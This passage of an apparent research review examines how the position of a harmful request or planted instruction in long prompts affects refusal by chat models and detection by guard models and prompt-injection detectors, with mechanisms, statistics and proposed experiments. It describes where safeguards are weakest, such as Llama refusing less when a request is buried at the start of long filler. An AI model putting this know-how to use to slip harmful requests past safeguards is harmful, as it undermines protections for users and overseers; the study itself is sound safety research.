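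Chen, Wu and Hu tested six guards on 960 prompts built with Shah and colleagues' method, with harmful requests at the front, middle and end. The guards caught 65% on average, ranging from 35% for NemotronGuardV2 to 92.5% for Qwen3Guard-Gen. The researchers published only totals for these prompts, so the results can't show whether the guards were weakest at the same positions as Llama.

### Listing harmful sentences

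Ghorbanpour and Fraser found a different pattern in general-purpose models. For the position test in their sentence-listing study, they built numbered lists of about 1,500 tokens from unrelated social media posts and comments. Harmful sentences made up a quarter of the text and were all placed in the first, middle or last third of the list. They ran 128 random versions of each arrangement. A typical list would have had about 50 sentences, 12 of them harmful.

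Llama 3 found more of the harmful sentences when they were at the start of the input than in the middle, and it found the fewest at the end. This held for hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The paper's appendix reports the same order for Qwen2.5. Mistral also did worst at the end, but it did slightly better in the middle than at the start on offensive language and toxic comments. The paper charts these results without giving exact rates, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

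Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited stretch of earlier text, favoured the middle. That seems unlikely, because a 1,500-token list would fit inside the original Mistral model's 4,096-token window.

All of the paper's position results come from 1,500-token lists, although it also comments on longer inputs. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested Qwen2.5 and Mistral on inputs of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, but in those tests they varied the share of harmful sentences, not their position. So it is unclear whether the weakness at the end would grow in a long document.

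### Detecting planted instructions

Detectors of planted instructions do not share one weak position. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, planted instructions at the start, middle or end of short documents from two question-answering datasets, with 900 documents from each. The table gives the share of plainly worded instructions that each detector caught in one of the datasets:

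| Detector | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta | 90.8% | 97.3% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B), a general-purpose model | 33.8% | 49.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2 (7B), a general-purpose model | 11.6% | 15.1% | 39.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% |
| DeBERTa, trained for this task | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Prompt Guard did best when the instruction was in the middle, the reverse of a U-shaped pattern. Llama 3 and Qwen2 did much better when it was at the end. Llama Guard 3 caught very little at any position, which is unsurprising because it was trained to detect harmful content, and an instruction to promote a website may contain none.

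The wording of the instruction could reverse the effect of position. When the instruction came with extra text designed to override the user's task, Llama 3 caught it 99.7% of the time at the start, 95.0% in the middle and 74.1% at the end. The extra text probably gave the detector a stronger clue than the instruction alone, but that does not explain why the end went from the easiest position to the hardest.

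Training can also make a detector weaker at some positions. Chen, Li and colleagues trained some detectors on documents with the instruction always in the same place. These detectors worked well at that position but much worse elsewhere, especially when that position was the start or the end. The DeBERTa detector in the table was trained on all three positions, and position had almost no effect on its performance. How a detector's performance varies with position may therefore depend as much on where harmful text appeared in its training examples as on how it processes long inputs.

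Another detector did slightly worse in the middle than elsewhere. In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on four combinations of documents and instructions. Accuracy was lowest in the middle in all four, but never more than 0.45 percentage points below the start, or about nine of the 2,000 documents in each combination. The effect may be real, since it appeared in all four combinations, but it is so small that it would hardly matter in practice.

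### Why do the tests disagree about the end?

The main conflict is between the guards, which detected harmful prompts relatively well at the end, and the models in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's test, which did worst there. The two tests differ in several ways:

| Feature | Guard test | Sentence-listing test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained guards | General-purpose models |
| Output | One label for the whole input | Numbers of the harmful sentences, in ascending order |
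| Task instructions | In each guard's own template | Before the text |
| Length | 256 to 32,768 words | 1,500 tokens |
| Harmful share | Usually under 1% in the longest inputs | 25% |
| Harmful text | Prompts or responses | Social media posts and comments |

Length is a poor explanation, because a list of 1,500 tokens is about 1,100 words long, and in 1,024-word inputs the guards already did better with prompts at the ends than in the middle. The share of harmful text also differed less at that length, since a 100-word passage makes up about 10% of a 1,024-word input. A higher share should make harm easier to find, and there is no obvious reason why it would make harm at the end especially hard to find.

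The output format is a more likely cause. A guard needs to detect only one harmful passage to label an input unsafe, but a model asked to list the harmful sentences has to find all of them. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that models often listed about the right number of sentences but chose the wrong ones. Because the list had to be in ascending order, a model that wrongly included some early sentences might stop before it reached the harmful ones at the end. The instructions also came before the text, so the sentences at the start were closest to the description of what to look for.

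The kind of harmful text may matter too. Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave models sentences to judge, not requests to a chatbot, so the guards' results for responses are a closer comparison than those for prompts. On responses, the guards also did best at the start and had no advantage at the end. This comparison removes much of the conflict, although the guards did about as well at the end as in the middle, while the other models did worse at the end.

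Results for Llama 3 (8B) are further evidence that weakness at the end of the input is not a fixed property of a model. It did worst at the end when listing harmful sentences, but best there when giving a yes-or-no answer about plainly worded planted instructions. The tests differed in both the output requested and the kind of text, so we can't tell which caused the change. Asking one model for both a single label and a list on the same inputs would separate the two effects.

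## Why would distance from the answer weaken refusal?

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful requests least often when they came at the start of a long prompt. It could still find them there, because it often carried them out. A good explanation therefore has to show why the model refuses less but can still follow the request. Guard models complicate this, because they caught harmful prompts better at the start and end of an input than in the middle.

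Several mechanisms could be at work, and they predict different curves:

| Possible mechanism | Where refusal should be strongest |
|---|---|
| Each token draws only on earlier tokens | Start |
| Position encodings give nearby tokens more weight | End |
| Refusal takes shape in the chat template, just before the answer | End, if the signal of harm fades on the way there |
| Filler takes attention away from the request | Equally weak everywhere |
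| In training, refusals come straight after requests | End |

Most of the evidence comes from short prompts, toy networks or guard models, so it bears only indirectly on refusal in long prompts.

### How the architecture favours early and nearby tokens

A language model processes its input in layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens through attention, using weights that add up to 100%. In a causal decoder, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this restriction favours the start of the input, and that adding layers increases this advantage.

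A three-token input is enough to show why. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. After one layer, the third token draws equally on all three. In the second layer, however, it attends to representations that are already mixtures, and the first token is part of every one of them. These are the third token's sources after each layer:

| Layers | From the first token | From the second | From the third |
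|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. For any later token *j*, the share after *t* layers stays below a limit that shrinks faster the later the token comes:

share of token *j* ≤ C × (1 − (*j* − 1) × ε)^*t*

Here C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. Real models have a limited number of layers. They also add each token's previous representation back in at every layer. The proof's equations omit this step, which probably slows the drift towards the start.

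This bias would give a harmful request at 0% depth an advantage over later text, but a smaller one than the theorem suggests, because the first token of a chat prompt is a template marker. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) relates the same bias to attention sinks, the first few tokens of a sequence, which attract a disproportionate share of attention.

Position encodings, which supply the model with information about the order of tokens, pull the other way. One kind, the decay mask, cuts a token's weight exponentially with distance. Llama and Qwen models use another kind, rotary encoding, which rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position. Under simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues show that rotary encoding also lowers the weight of distant tokens, though much more gently:

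weight at distance *x* ∝ e^(−c × *x*² × θ²)

The angle θ is typically about 1/10,000 per token. If the constant c were 1, a token 1,000 tokens away would keep 99% of its weight, and one 20,000 tokens away would keep 2%. The value of c for a given model is unknown, and many models built for long inputs use a smaller θ, so the example shows only that an effect too small to notice over one page could become large over thirty pages.

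When both forces act together in a model with *t* layers and a decay mask of strength *m*, a token's influence peaks at about *t* ÷ (e^*m* − 1) tokens from the end of the prompt. For 32 layers and a strength of 0.01, that is about 3,200 tokens from the end, or 84% depth in a 20,000-token prompt. Influence falls off on both sides of the peak, so the curve is a hump rather than the U shape of the "lost in the middle" effect.

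Wu and colleagues also trained small networks on sequences of eight labelled items. The networks had to give the label of the item that matched a final query. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks favoured early items, and position encodings reduced this preference. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the training data always put the matching item first or last, and only in networks with position encodings.

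This result conflicts with Chowdhury's theoretical account, in which the architecture produces the U before any training. The toy networks can't resolve this conflict because their eight-item inputs are much shorter than a 20,000-token prompt. But they do show that training data can produce a U that the same architecture does not produce by itself.

Neither architectural force explains both Llama's refusals and its compliance. A preference for the start of the input should have made refusals most common for requests placed there, but they were least common. A preference for nearby tokens fits the refusals, but it should also have made Llama carry out late requests more often than early ones, and Llama carried out early requests more often. Both forces change how much weight the whole request receives, so they would tend to strengthen or weaken refusal and compliance together.

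### Refusal takes shape just before the answer

Recognising harm and refusing appear to be separate steps inside a model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared models' internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. They chose these points because models refused much less often when those markers were missing.

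The internal states for harmful instructions clustered together at the end of the instruction, whether or not the model then refused. At the end of the prompt, the states clustered by whether the model refused, so harmful instructions that it accepted sat close to harmless ones. The model seems to encode harmfulness by the end of the instruction and the decision to refuse a few tokens later.

To test whether these signals cause behaviour, Zhao and colleagues altered models' internal states for harmless instructions. Adding the harmfulness signal made models refuse and change their answer from "No" to "Certainly" when asked whether the instruction could cause harm. Adding the refusal signal also made models refuse, but they generally still answered "No" to the question about harm.

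The second result is weaker than it looks. A reader commenting on the researchers' summary of the work pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal signal may act shallowly, by promoting words typical of refusals. If "No" is one of those words, the signal could produce that answer regardless of how the model judged the instruction. The clustering results do not depend on this test.

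Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that the closing markers have a large role in refusal. They studied six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length. On harmful requests, many attention heads (the separate units that compute attention within a layer) shifted their attention from the instruction to the closing markers. In one head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attention at the last token went to the word "tea" in a harmless request but to the marker "assistant" in a harmful one.

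Leong and colleagues tested whether the markers cause the refusal, which a shift in attention alone doesn't show. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the information its attention heads took from either the markers or the instruction with information from a harmless request. They measured how close the model was to complying with a classifier that told harmful from harmless inputs with 98.7% accuracy. Replacing the information from the markers in a few heads moved the models strongly towards compliance, while replacing the information from the instruction had much less effect in most models. By the time the answer starts, refusal therefore depends more on information already carried from the request to the markers than on the request's own tokens.

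This helps to locate the failure in long prompts. When Shah and colleagues put the request first and lengthened the filler after it, attack success against Llama more than doubled. Later text can't change how the model represents the request's own tokens, so Llama's signal of harm at the end of the request should have stayed the same. The problem must have arisen later, either in passing information from the request to the closing markers or in turning that information into a refusal there.

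Distance may weaken refusal more than compliance because a refusal normally has to begin in the first few words of the answer, so it depends on the signal from the request at that moment. A model that complies can attend to the request again for every token it writes. The signal from an early request might therefore be too weak to trigger a refusal but strong enough to guide a long harmful answer. This explanation would fit Llama's curves, but it is an inference from experiments on short prompts.

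Those experiments also don't show how the signal of harm reaches the closing markers in a long prompt. In a short prompt, the user's message ends with the request, but when a long prompt begins with the request, thousands of tokens of filler separate it from the markers. The signal might reach the markers directly from the request or through filler tokens that have absorbed some of it, and it could fade differently along each route.

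### Models can register harm without refusing

Later work supports the idea that recognising harm and refusing are separate. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the internal signals for each were closely linked in the early layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and almost independent in the deep layers. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports that simple classifiers could detect harmful prompts from a model's internal states with up to 99% accuracy, even when the model went on to comply.

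A stronger judgement of harm does not always bring more refusal. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, isolated internal signals specific to 11 categories of harm and added them to models as they processed harmless instructions. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct varied widely between categories:

| Signal added | Rise in "could cause harm" answers | Refusals caused |
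|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

These two categories are exceptions. Across all 11 categories, signals that made Qwen classify more instructions as harmful usually also caused more refusals, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

A test of recognition therefore can't replace a test of refusal when measuring the effect of position. A model could recognise harm equally well at every depth and still refuse less often when the request is at the start. Recognition can also fail in long inputs, as it often does in guard models, whose only task is to recognise harm.

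### How filler dilutes attention

Adding filler reduces the share of attention that a request receives, even if nothing else changes. Attention weights come from a softmax, a formula that turns scores into shares of a fixed total. If every filler token has a weight of 1, the request's share is:

share = (request tokens × weight) ÷ (request tokens × weight + filler tokens)

A 50-token request in which each token has a weight of 20 gets the following shares:

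| Filler tokens | Calculation | Request's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 ÷ 2,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 ÷ 6,000 | 17% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 ÷ 21,000 | 4.8% |

To get back to 50% against 20,000 filler tokens, each request token would need a weight of 400. Because the softmax uses exponentials, increasing the weight from 20 to 400 only requires raising the token's score from about 3 above the filler's to about 6 above it. A model that separates relevant from irrelevant text more sharply can therefore compensate for a lot of filler, which may be why newer models retrieve facts so well from long inputs.

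This share, like the averaging probe's score, does not depend on depth. Dilution alone can therefore explain why a long prompt lowers refusal overall, but not why placing the request at one position lowers refusal more than placing it at another.

However, dilution can reveal a bias that doesn't affect refusals in short prompts. Suppose that distance halves the weight of a request at the start, from 20 to 10, and that the model refuses only if the request gets at least 3% of attention. With 1,000 filler tokens, the request gets 33% at the start and 50% at the end, so the model refuses both. With 20,000, it gets 2.4% at the start and 4.8% at the end, so the model refuses only the late one. The threshold is invented, but the pattern resembles the guard results, in which the gap for prompts between the ends and the middle widened as inputs grew.

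### From attention to verdict in guard models

Chen, Wu and Hu measured dilution directly in six of the guard models they tested by tracking attention from the last token before the verdict. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The filler's share rose, while the share on the guards' fixed template text fell slightly in most models.

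The inputs became 128 times longer, but attention fell much less than length alone would suggest. In the simple formula, attention to a 100-word passage with a constant weight of 20 per word would have fallen by a factor of 16. Part of the difference could come from the fixed template text, which the formula leaves out but which receives some attention at every length.

The next step is the guard's score for each possible label:

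margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

A guard flags an input when its margin is positive. In long inputs, margins for unsafe passages shrank in all six guards, and many fell below zero in several of them. When Chen, Wu and Hu filled the input with copies of the unsafe passage instead of harmless text, attention to unsafe text did not fall and margins showed no general decline.

Across 48 combinations of guard and length, more attention to the passage correlated with larger margins, and larger margins correlated with higher recall. With length held constant, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.83. Chen, Wu and Hu describe this as evidence consistent with a causal chain, not proof of one. The 48 points come from only six guards, so general differences between guards could explain part of the correlation.

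Interventions provide stronger evidence. In inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, the researchers restricted what the guards could attend to:

| Text available to the guard, besides its template | Unsafe inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| The whole input | 47.8% |
| Only the unsafe passage | 70.2% |
| The same amount of random filler, without the passage | 24.0% |

Removing the filler restored most of the lost recall, and the same six guards averaged about 79% on the shortest inputs. Shortening the input helped only when the unsafe passage remained, so length alone was not the main problem.

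In the last row, the guards surprisingly flagged nearly a quarter of inputs even though the unsafe passage was hidden. Many of these may have been false alarms, since the same guards flagged about 17% of safe inputs in the main test. The filler tokens might also have retained some information from the passage. Either way, some of the 47.8% in the first row probably did not come from reading the passage directly.

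The most active 5% of attention heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention on the unsafe passage. Chen, Wu and Hu selected the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to the unsafe passage than to the filler. Multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall slightly.

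This confirms that attention in those heads affects the verdict, but 6.4 points is about a fifth of the drop relative to short inputs. Most of the drop may involve other heads, or information that never reached the last token through these heads.

Dilution explains the falling average, but the lower recall in the middle must have a separate mechanism. The attention figures combine passages at all five depths, so they can't show whether passages in the middle received less attention than those at the ends.

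Dilution also does not easily explain the effects of on-topic filler. Shah and colleagues suggest that this filler draws attention away from the harmful request, which would explain why it raised attack success against Llama more than random web-page code did. If each filler token had a weight of 2 in the formula, the request's share against 20,000 tokens would fall from 4.8% to 2.4%. But on-topic filler slightly improved the guards' recall. Chen, Wu and Hu think related text keeps the subject of risk active in the model. Both ideas are guesses, because a chatbot and a guard may use the same text differently, and Shah and colleagues did not measure attention.

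### Training examples in which a refusal follows at once

Shah and colleagues offer several explanations for the position effect, some of which conflict. They attribute the high attack success at the start to greater attention there, but elsewhere suggest that models give more weight to nearby tokens, which would favour the end. The analysis by Wu, Wang and colleagues shows that both biases could exist in the same model, but the combined curve would then depend on which was stronger. As with the architectural forces, each explanation accounts for only half of Llama's behaviour.

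Shah and colleagues' suggestion about training data is more promising because it applies specifically to refusal. A model trained on short requests followed immediately by refusals may learn to refuse when a harmful request appears directly before the closing markers. Its training in following instructions covers a much wider range of examples, which may include long documents with the instruction at the start. Refusal would then weaken as the request moved further from the answer, but the model would still be able to follow the request, as happened with Llama.

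Safety training also more easily explains why models differ. Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the filler after a harmful task got longer, but GPT-5 did not. Nearly all chat models use causal attention, but each developer has its own safety training. In the toy networks of Wu, Wang and colleagues, changing the training data alone was enough to alter the position curve. Training data also affected detectors of planted instructions, which worked well only when the instruction was in the same position as in their training examples.

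The same idea might also explain the guards' U-shaped curve on prompts. In a short training example, the harmful text is next to both the opening and closing markers of the user's message. In a long input, harmful text at the start or end is still next to one set of markers, but harmful text in the middle is next to neither. However, a chatbot's training examples have the same layout, so refusals should also form a U if this explanation is right. Qwen's did, but Llama's did not.

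A direct experiment is missing. Huang and colleagues trained models on long safety examples but did not measure refusal at different depths. A researcher could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same requests and refusals, adding the same amount of harmless text to each example. The text would go between the request and the refusal for the first copy, and before the request for the second. Dilution would then be the same for both. If the difference in refusal between requests at the start and end of the input shrank only in the first copy, that would strongly support the training explanation. If it persisted in both, position encodings would become the more likely cause.

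### Does long reasoning add distance?

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before their final answer, so even a request at the end of the prompt can be far from that answer. In a 20,000-token prompt without reasoning, a request at the end is next to the answer and one at the start is 20,000 tokens away. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, those distances grow to about 10,000 and 30,000 tokens. If distance from the final answer is what matters, reasoning should weaken refusal at every position, and most of the gap in refusal rates between late and early requests should disappear.

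Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that an internal signal linked to refusal weakened as harmless reasoning before the answer grew longer. This result is equally consistent with distance weakening refusal and with dilution, because longer reasoning adds both distance and competing text.

The content of the reasoning probably matters as much as its length. A model that writes "this request asks for help with fraud" restates the harm close to its answer, whereas reasoning about an unrelated problem only adds filler. In the book experiment by Fu and colleagues, GPT-oss-20b missed the harmful aim far less often when it reasoned longest. Some of that reasoning was about the inserted request, so more of it gave the model more chances to detect the harm.

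Reasoning also makes it less clear where a refusal begins. The experiments on closing markers used models that answer immediately, so the refusal had to start right after the markers. In a reasoning model, the refusal can begin in the first few lines of reasoning, close to the end of the prompt, or much later. If it usually begins early, a late request would still be more likely to be refused than an early one, however long the reasoning became. Measuring the refusal signal throughout the reasoning, with the same request at the start and at the end of the prompt, would show whether the request's distance from the start of the reasoning or from the final answer matters.

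## How much of a measured position effect comes from something other than position?

When researchers move a harmful request within a long prompt, they usually change other things too. The words around the request may differ, the request may split a document, or the model may lose track of its task. Any of these changes could create a position effect or hide one.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses harmful requests more often when they come late in the input than when they come early. Position is probably a cause of this difference, though the true size of its effect is uncertain. It is less clear that position causes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's lower refusal rate for requests in the middle.

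### Different words at different positions

Shah and colleagues used a different wording for each of the three positions in their HarmBench test. A request at the start included an instruction to use the text below, and a request at the end referred to the text above. A request in the middle referred to both, and only a comma separated it from the second half of the filler.

This could explain part of Qwen's dip. A request that trails off into an educational passage is easy to mistake for part of the passage, so Qwen may have missed it because of how it was inserted rather than how deep it was.

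This objection applies less to Llama's results. The paper's appendix gives a single wording for all the middle positions, so wording can't explain differences among them, and Llama's refusals rose steadily across the whole range. The browser-agent test also worded the goal identically at both positions, and the agent still did more harm when the goal came first. But the text just before the answer also differed in that test. It was a worked example when the goal came first and the goal itself when the goal came last.

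### Filler before and after the request

In a prompt of fixed length, moving a request towards the end puts more filler before it and less after it. If the model then refuses more often, the cause could be the longer text before the request or the shorter distance between the request and the answer. Testing at only one prompt length can't separate these causes.

The content of earlier text matters as well as its amount. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* measured how often nine models complied with the same small request after different earlier turns. Compliance fell in all nine after the model had answered a harmless question. After the model had refused a large request on an unrelated topic, compliance fell in seven models but rose in the two largest Opus models. Every model complied more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than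 in either of these cases. The conversations were short, but they show that earlier text can raise or lower refusal.

Filler can also contain harmful content. One kind of filler in *When Refusals Fail* was other task descriptions, some of them harmful, with an instruction to ignore them. An agent that refuses such a prompt may be reacting to the filler. The researchers also worried that on-topic filler, such as articles related to fraud or disinformation, could increase refusals.

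The type of filler also affected performance. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the filler was unrelated fiction, followed by on-topic text, random tokens and other tasks. A position effect measured with random tokens may therefore be larger or smaller in ordinary prose. The project also used the same set of random tokens for every model, so its error bars don't include any variation from using a different set.

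### When failure looks like safety

A model that loses track of its task may produce nothing harmful without having refused. As Chu and colleagues lengthened the input in their translation tests by repeating a hateful passage, harmful translations fell slightly in four of the six models, though the models had not become stricter. When the researchers read the responses, they found some that expressed confusion, for example by asking the user to stop repeating the text. Vicuna also produced fewer harmful translations when the hateful share of the document was smaller, mainly because its output became unstable.

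The same problem can make a guard model look worse than it is. Chen, Wu and Hu tested YuFeng-XGuard-8B on 320 prompts that put many harmful example dialogues before a request. The guard's recall was 10.6%, but 88.1% of its outputs contained no readable verdict because the examples had disrupted its usual format. About 89% of the readable verdicts were correct. Both figures are useful because an unreadable verdict is a real failure in a product, but the low recall is weak evidence of whether the guard could recognise harm.

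Confusion can also increase refusals, as *When Refusals Fail* suggests may have happened in very long inputs. But confusion may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals began to rise at about 50,000 tokens for tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities, earlier than for other kinds of harm, whereas confusion alone should have affected all the categories similarly. This is weak evidence, because the benchmark has only five or six distinct tasks in each category.

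Some refusals are delayed, meaning that the agent refuses only after it has begun to act. For example, it might search for material for a disinformation campaign and then refuse to post the result. The harm score in *When Refusals Fail* gives credit for the completed steps, so one run can count as both a refusal and a partly completed harmful task. Only a small percentage of refusals were delayed, but that share grew with input length, so the same refusal rate can mean less protection in a long prompt than in a short one. The analysis of delayed refusals covers only filler placed after the task, so it can't show whether position affects the delay.

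### Judges that make different mistakes at different positions

Chu and colleagues switched to human labels because the length, share and position of harmful text carry over from the input to the response, where they can mislead an automatic judge. For example, a harmful passage appears in the same place in a translation as in the original. A judge that misses harmful text in the middle, as several guard models do, would report fewer harmful translations for that position even if position had no effect on the translating model. With human labels, this error can't explain the peaks in the middle.

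Human labelers also caught harmful replies that sounded like refusals. Some models declined to translate a passage but offered a "more polite" version that was still harmful. A program that looks for stock refusal phrases would count these replies as refusals.

Whether judging errors distort a position curve depends on whether they vary with position:

measured success = true success × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true success) × false alarm rate

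Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If the true attack success rate is 50% with the request at the start of the input and 20% with it at the end, the measured rates are 50% and 32%. The judge's errors shrink the gap from 30 points to 18, even though its error rates are the same at both positions.

Now suppose the true rate is 30% at both positions, but the judge's false alarm rate is 35% at the start, perhaps because answers there repeat more of the on-topic filler. The measured rates become 48.5% at the start and 38% at the end, a gap of 10.5 points caused entirely by the judge's errors.

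Judges' error rates can vary by more than 20 points. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing features such as a response's style could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 points. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two standard judges on 5.27 million outputs and found biases of up to 25% for specific attacks and 24% across models.

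In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) checked four judges against 6,642 human labels. On a balanced set of responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct harmful requests. Shah and colleagues followed HarmBench's scoring procedure and tested the same Llama model, so similar errors may affect their results.

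For the 45% figure, Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels only for responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. A judge should do better on a normal mixture of responses, so the figure doesn't mean that judge-scored success rates are no better than guesses.

As the request moved later in the input, Llama used stock refusal phrases more often and the classifier found fewer harmful answers. An error in the classifier alone would not produce both changes. Qwen's dip depends more on the classifier, because the claim that Qwen missed requests in the middle assumes that its non-refusals there were harmless.

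### How much could be chance?

Llama's attack success rate of 58.8% with long filler corresponds to 47 of 80 requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas for the uncertainty in such a rate:

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of requests)

95% interval = rate ± 1.96 × standard error

The standard error here is √(0.588 × 0.412 ÷ 80), or 0.055, so the interval is 58.8% plus or minus about 11 points, or roughly 48% to 70%.

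These formulas give margins that are slightly too narrow for small tests. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The problem is worst when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If none of 80 requests succeeded, the usual formula would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, would run from 0% to 4.6%. For 47 successes out of 80, the two methods give nearly the same interval.

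Comparing the same requests at two positions can detect much smaller differences than comparing two overall rates. In this invented example, 80 requests each appear once at the start and once at the end:

| | Harmful answer at the end | No harmful answer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer at the start | 26 | 14 |
| No harmful answer at the start | 2 | 38 |

Attacks succeed 50% of the time when the harmful request is at the start of the input and 35% when it is at the end. If the two rates came from separate sets of requests, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of 15 points and could be due to chance. Comparing each request with itself at the two positions narrows the margin to about 9 points. For 64 requests, the result was the same at both positions, so they don't affect the difference. Of the 16 whose result changed, 14 succeeded only at the start. If position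 had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 240 experiments.

Shah and colleagues' published curves show only overall rates, so readers can't make this more precise comparison.

### How many runs did each study make?

A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines how a judge's verdict can also vary. Repeating each prompt averages out some of this randomness.

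| Study | Items at each position | Same items at every position? | Runs per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 80 requests | Yes | Not stated |
| *When Refusals Fail* | 44 tasks | Yes | At least 3 |
| Chu and colleagues | 94 passages | Yes | Not stated for the position test |
| Chen, Wu and Hu | About 150 harmful prompts at each length | Apparently not | Not stated; the settings remove randomness |

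Shah and colleagues mention 100 runs only for a separate analysis of computing costs. Most of their main success rates, including 58.8% and 42.5%, fit a whole number of successes out of 80, as expected from a single run. Mistral's 54.5% does not, so the number of runs may have differed between models. The error bars in *When Refusals Fail* show one standard deviation, so they are not 95% intervals.

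Running the same requests more times can't replace testing more requests. In an example by Miller where the questions range evenly from easy to hard, having the model answer each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Pairing and repetition work best together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions. Comparing two models' answers to the same questions and averaging repeated runs reduces the smallest statistically significant difference between the models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

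Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, to remove randomness can distort the result. Chu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01, and Chen, Wu and Hu used zero. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of starting its answer with a refusal when the request comes first and a 55% chance when it comes last. At zero temperature, it always picks the more likely opening, so it never refuses the early request and always refuses the late one. The difference for that request grows from 10 points to 100. Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise.

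Studies being compared also have to use the same number of attempts per request. A request with a 20% chance of succeeding on one attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable.

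### A test that would separate the causes

A better experiment would vary the amount of filler before and after the request independently. Using 0, 10,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens on each side would give 16 combinations. The request would have the same wording in all of them and would go between complete documents. A few extra prompts could place it in the middle of a document to measure the effect of the interruption.

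Each harmful request would have a harmless counterpart of similar length and form. For example, a request for a letter threatening a witness could be paired with a request for a letter thanking one. Failures to respond to the harmless requests would show where in the input the model misses requests.

The main explanations predict different results, compared with sending the request alone:

| Explanation | Refusals with 20,000 tokens before | With 20,000 tokens after | With 10,000 on each side | Harmless twin |
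|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in the middle | Little change | Little change | Fewer | Missed more often with filler on both sides |
| Recency | Little change | Fewest | In between | Completed at every position |
| Primacy | Fewest | Little change | In between | Completed at every position |
| Dilution alone | Fewer | Equally few | Equally few | Any decline is the same at every position |
| Confusion from length | More | Equally many | Equally many | Refused more often too |

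If the model processes a request in the middle of the input but doesn't detect that it is harmful, it should refuse less often there, while its responses to a matched harmless request should not change. If the earlier position effects came from changes in wording or from split documents, refusal rates should not vary with position once both are removed.

The combinations with equal filler on both sides would separate depth from distance. A request with 10,000 tokens on each side and one with 80,000 on each side are both at 50% depth, but the second is eight times as far from the answer. If the model refused the second request less often, depth could not explain the drop, but dilution still could, so researchers would also compare prompts of equal length.

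The harmless twins would help separate missed requests from weaker refusal. Suppose the model refuses 54% of harmful requests at the end and 30% at the start. If it completes 90% of the harmless twins at the end and 50% at the start, it refuses about 60% of the requests it detects at both positions (0.54 ÷ 0.90 and 0.30 ÷ 0.50). If it instead completes 90% of the twins at both positions, the refusal rate among detected requests falls from 60% at the end to 33% at the start. The estimate is rough, because harmful wording may be easier to detect than harmless wording.

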